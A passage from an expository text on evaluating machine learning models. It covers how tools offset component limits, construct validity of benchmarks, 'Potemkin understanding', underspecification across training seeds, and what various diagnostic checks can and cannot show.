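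With a calculator, a model only has to enter the problem and copy the result. In one run in the dataset *llm calculations v02*, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then a very old model, gave 347 × 147 as 50,909. With a calculator, it gave the correct answer, 51,009. In Bie and colleagues' addition tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy stayed close to 100% at all lengths when it could run code, while every model without code fell well below that.

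A limit on one component therefore does not mean that the whole system must fail. Dziri and colleagues came close to assuming this when they wrote that step-by-step instructions cannot resolve the basic difficulty of producing an answer one token at a time. They did recommend adding planning modules and methods for revising answers. Their experiments supported their claim for the models of early 2023, but it was too general. Bolton and colleagues point out that language models have since solved open research problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, while remaining unreliable at arithmetic without tools.

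A component's limit carries over to the whole system only if the system has no other way to do the task. A theorem about single-pass computation applies to a model that has to answer at once, and an argument about compounding errors applies to one that never checks its work. Neither applies to a system that sends the problem to a calculator. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answer with a calculator is likewise no evidence that the network itself can multiply. The component's weakness can still matter if the system doesn't use its tools properly. Gemini's remaining errors with code execution occurred when it did the calculation without running code or miscopied the result.

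## What evaluators wrongly infer from a high score, and how to check

When a model scores 90% on a test of some rule, evaluators often conclude that it has learned the rule. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The model answered 90% of the test items correctly.
2. It would answer about 90% of new items from the same source correctly.
3. Only a model that follows the rule could score that high on such items.
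4. The model therefore follows the rule.
5. It will therefore do about as well on any other items that the rule covers.

Step 2 is usually safe. With 1,000 randomly chosen items, luck rarely moves a score of 90% by more than two points, though the step can fail if the training data contained the test items or close copies of them. Step 3 fails because the bigram model that scored 96% ("A model of word pairs that picks out correct English questions") and the BagNet that scored 87.6% ("Image models that ignore how parts are arranged") could not represent the structure their tests seemed to require. Step 5 is also doubtful, since a model that follows the rule may make more mistakes on harder items.

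A high score may still be some evidence for the rule. How much depends on how often models without the rule would score as high:

$$\frac{P(\text{rule}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{no rule}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{rule})}{P(\text{no rule})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{rule})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{no rule})}$$

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to have the rule or not, and 80% of models with the rule would score at least 90%. If 60% of models without the rule would also score that high, such a score raises the probability that the model has the rule from 50% to only 57%. If only 2% of them would, the probability rises to 98%.

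### Whether a test measures what it is named for

Construct validity, a concept from psychology, is the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about an ability (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, *Measuring what Matters*, 2025). A test can therefore be valid for one claim and not for another. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, to be generally valid as a test of such problems. It is less clearly a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some were trained on GSM8K questions.

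Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024:

| What the benchmark's paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

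Nearly half of the definitions covered concepts with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. These figures describe what papers report, not how many of the benchmarks are invalid. A test may be sound even if its paper never argues for it, or have an undiscovered cue even if its paper does. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

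The review by Bean and colleagues found that at least 27% of the benchmarks included items chosen because they were easy to obtain. It gives the example of AIME, a math competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on AIME would not predict how well a model handles the larger numbers in "Language models multiplying long numbers".

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical signs of validity. For convergent validity, scores on different tests of one ability, such as the math benchmarks MATH, FrontierMath and AIME, should rise and fall together across models. For discriminant validity, those scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. But scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests share a cue. In both SNLI and MNLI, the wording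 of the hypothesis often reveals the label ("Entailment judgements made without sentence structure or logic"), so similar scores on the two would not prove that either measures inference.

### Tests designed for people

Exams work for people partly because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a definition. Let f be an interpretation of a concept, meaning a function that marks each relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of it. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F<sub>h</sub> the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions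 S for which

$$f\in F_h \ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must therefore have understood the concept. This conclusion doesn't hold for a language model if its interpretation lies outside F<sub>h</sub>, the set of human interpretations, as it may. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "Potemkin understanding" for a model that answers the keystone correctly but doesn't have the correct interpretation, f*. If an architecture cannot represent f*, any model with that architecture that passes the keystone has Potemkin understanding.

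The researchers asked seven language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. It also misclassified about 28% of given examples, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when asked to use it, and then correctly judged that its words didn't rhyme.

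The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* argues that students also memorize definitions and standard problems without understanding them, and that the paper it criticizes, by Mancoridis and colleagues, has no human scores for comparison. Both objections are fair. To check whether the tasks were too hard for people, Mancoridis and colleagues only looked at examples of the models' errors. They did test a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and found that models passing it did only modestly better on further questions. The post accepts the results as some evidence that language models generalize badly, and guesses that people would fail less than 20–30% of the time. Its figures for producing and editing examples are too low, because it halves them to undo a rescaling that the paper applied only to classification.

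The experiment shows that these models, from 2024 and early 2025, could often define a concept without being able to use it reliably. It doesn't rule out that some people would do the same. The more general argument still holds, because exam writers choose questions with human mistakes in mind, and models may make different ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions models that could name a celebrity's parent but could not name the celebrity when given the parent, and describes their understanding as "real but uneven".

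Having a model check its own work is no substitute for checking its answers against an outside standard, because a model that follows the same misleading cue every time would be perfectly consistent. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested the self-consistency of ten models, most of them newer. For example, a model might have to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, and then answer it. The more consistent models tended to repeat more of a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, though ten models are too few to establish why.

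### Equal scores from different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with nearly the same test score. This becomes a problem when the models behave differently outside the test.

They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day. That rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Early data therefore fit both pairs equally well. But the largest share of the population infected at any one time is

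$$1-\frac{1+\ln R}{R},\qquad R=\beta D$$

which is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting values. They tested all 50 networks on the standard test, on distorted versions of its images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

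| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The spread on pixelated images was more than 20 times the spread on the standard test. A network's ImageNet score also had no clear correlation with its score on the distorted images, so choosing the best of the 50 by the standard test would not reliably have picked a good one for pixelated images. Underspecification explains only these differences between networks, not the drop they all shared, from an average of 76% to 20%.

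Reliance on a cue can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers also measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a cue improves the test score. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had made around suspicious ones. If such marks add information that the rest of the image lacks, any model that gets the best possible score must use them, and retraining with a new seed won't change that. When the problem is underspecification, some runs may produce a model that follows the rule, but the score can't be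 used to tell which ones. No run will produce such a model if the architecture cannot represent the rule. An evaluator judging an architecture that can represent it should therefore test several copies trained with different seeds.

### What each check can show

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberately limited model | How high a model can score without the ability | Whether a stronger model got its score in the same way |
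| Partial-input baseline | That part of each question gives away some answers | Whether a model with the full question uses this |
| Challenge set | Whether a model relies on a particular cue | Whether it relies on cues nobody has thought of |
| Longer inputs | Whether a solution stops working beyond the training lengths | That it works at every length |
| Split by overall function | Whether a model can compute a combination with a new result | Which part of the task caused a failure |
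| Inspection of internal computation | Which internal information the answers depend on | That a rule is absent because nobody found it |

Running a limited model on the benchmark is often the easiest check. If the model scores 85%, no score up to 85% requires the ability it lacks. A low score is less informative, since training may not have found the best solution the architecture allows. *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (Kodner and Gupta, 2020) criticizes a popular kind of grammar test, in which a model trains on sentences made from a template and must then distinguish them from similar-looking sentences with different syntax. If a model that doesn't represent syntax can pass such a test, passing it is not evidence that a model does. When a stronger model beats the limited one, the extra points may come from something other than the ability the limited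 model lacks. For short reviews, better word vectors could explain much of a language model's lead over a classifier that uses only word counts (see "Text classifiers that ignore word order").

Partial-input baselines test the questions more than the model, and they miss cues that are visible only in the whole question, such as word overlap between a premise and its hypothesis.

A challenge set can detect that kind of cue. It should include control items, written in the same style, on which the cue and the rule give the same answer. HANS includes such controls, and the models scored nearly perfectly on them, so the unfamiliar style probably didn't cause their failures on the rest. D'Amour and colleagues also describe contrastive tests, which change one thing about an input and check whether the output changes as it should. The number of items matters too. A model that gets all 300 items right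 could still have an error rate of nearly 1% on items of that kind, because a model with that rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time.

The way accuracy falls on longer inputs helps show whether a model learned the general rule. Even a model that applies the rule throughout may get gradually worse, because occasional errors add up over more steps. A sudden drop just beyond the training lengths is better evidence that the model's solution depends on those lengths. But position numbers that didn't appear in training can also cause a sudden drop, and they were part of the problem with parity ("Transformers of fixed depth on tasks that need many steps in sequence").

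When evaluators split the data by overall function, no combination in the test gives the same results as one in the training data. Transformers scored close to zero on this split ("Transformers on new combinations of known functions"). Evaluators need to know all the functions and be able to run them, so the method suits artificial tasks and some computer code much better than ordinary language.

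A theorem can suggest what to test, as it did for LIMIT ("Search systems that store each document as one vector"), but a model may fail the test for a different reason than the one in the theorem. The single-vector models tested on LIMIT also did badly on versions that short vectors could handle in principle.

All of these checks except inspection examine only a model's answers. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behavior from systematic internal representations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an internal feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to code that draws eyes. Strengthening another feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, made Claude describe its own physical form as the bridge. But finding a feature for a concept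 doesn't show that the model has a rule for combining concepts.

*Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks* (Pavlick, 2022) describes a more direct test. Image networks learned 18 made-up labels, such as "dax" and "blick", each for one combination of shape, layout and stroke. The researchers trained a classifier to read the layout from a network's internal vectors, then removed that information. The shape and stroke were still readable, so the network had stored the parts separately. If it also built its labels from those parts, removing the layout should have left it unable to distinguish between labels that differed only in layout. The evidence that this happened was mixed.

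### When a shortcut is good enough

An evaluator may not need to know whether a model follows the rule. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that nobody credits a successful X-ray classifier with understanding vision. People conclude only that it will do well on similar X-rays. That conclusion is step 2 of the argument.

In the 1,000-question example ("What an architectural limitation is and what a benchmark score shows"), the model that used a cue and the model that followed the rule but sometimes slipped both scored 90%. If the cue and the rule disagree on a share q of the inputs in use, the cue model is right on 1 − q of them, while the rule model is still right on 90%. The cue model is more accurate whenever q is below 10%. But its errors all fall on the same kind of input, which matters if those inputs come from one hospital's patients. The share q can also grow, for instance when spammers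 learn which words a filter looks for.

People use heuristics too, and crowdworkers got only about three quarters of the HANS items right. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of comparing machines with an inflated idea of what people can do. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that rules are not sufficient for mastering a language and are only sometimes necessary. Many researchers have held models to a stricter standard. The paper cites a survey of 79 people working on language processing, in which 87% thought language models were not compositional enough and 39% thought explicit symbolic rules were required. The argument from human performance is much weaker for multiplication, where a procedure gives the right answer every time, whatever mistakes people make.

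### Failing a test without lacking the rule

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that unsupported objects fall, and drop things because they have poor control of their hands.

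Machines can fail for similarly superficial reasons. Some image networks confidently label a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle". No person would say this unprompted, but the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people chose between the network's label and others from the same list, they agreed with the network more often than expected by chance. The language model that answered YES to every logic question got most of them right when only its cut-off was moved.

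Firestone thinks some failures are more than superficial. For example, nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and sharper eyesight could not explain why people did better. The distinction between superficial and deeper failures is most useful for models that could represent the rule a task requires. If a proof shows that a model cannot represent it, a more suitable test cannot reveal a hidden competence.

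The usual behavioral test for compositional structure, the property Fodor and Pylyshyn described, is to train a model on, say, blue squares and red circles and then show it a blue circle. In a related argument, Pavlick calls success on such tests "neither necessary nor sufficient" for compositional structure.

A model's success on a supposedly new combination, such as a blue circle, does not prove that it built the combination from "blue" and "circle". The training data of current models are too large to inspect fully, so the combination may have been in them. Even if it was not, the model may have interpolated between training examples.

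A compositional system can fail a test of combining known parts because it misperceives a part or lets its expectations outweigh what it perceives. Suppose 95% of the circles a system has seen were red and 5% were blue, and a blurry image is four times as likely to come from a blue circle as from a red one. The odds of red are then 0.95 to 0.05 × 4, or 4.75 to 1. A system that represents color and shape separately and weighs the evidence correctly would answer "red circle". If the circle was actually blue, an evaluator would count this answer as a failure to combine known parts.

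The same ambiguity affects tests of grammar. In an experiment that Pavlick describes, BERT had to choose between verb forms such as "run" and "runs", and it made more errors on verbs that were rare in its training text. A model that followed the agreement rule perfectly would not show this pattern. A model that had memorized which nouns go with which verbs would show it, but so would a model that follows the rule and sometimes mistakes a rare singular word for a plural. To tell the last two apart, Pavlick proposes testing pairs of nouns and verbs that never occurred together in training, and checking whether the wrong choices can be traced to words the model had misjudged as singular or plural.
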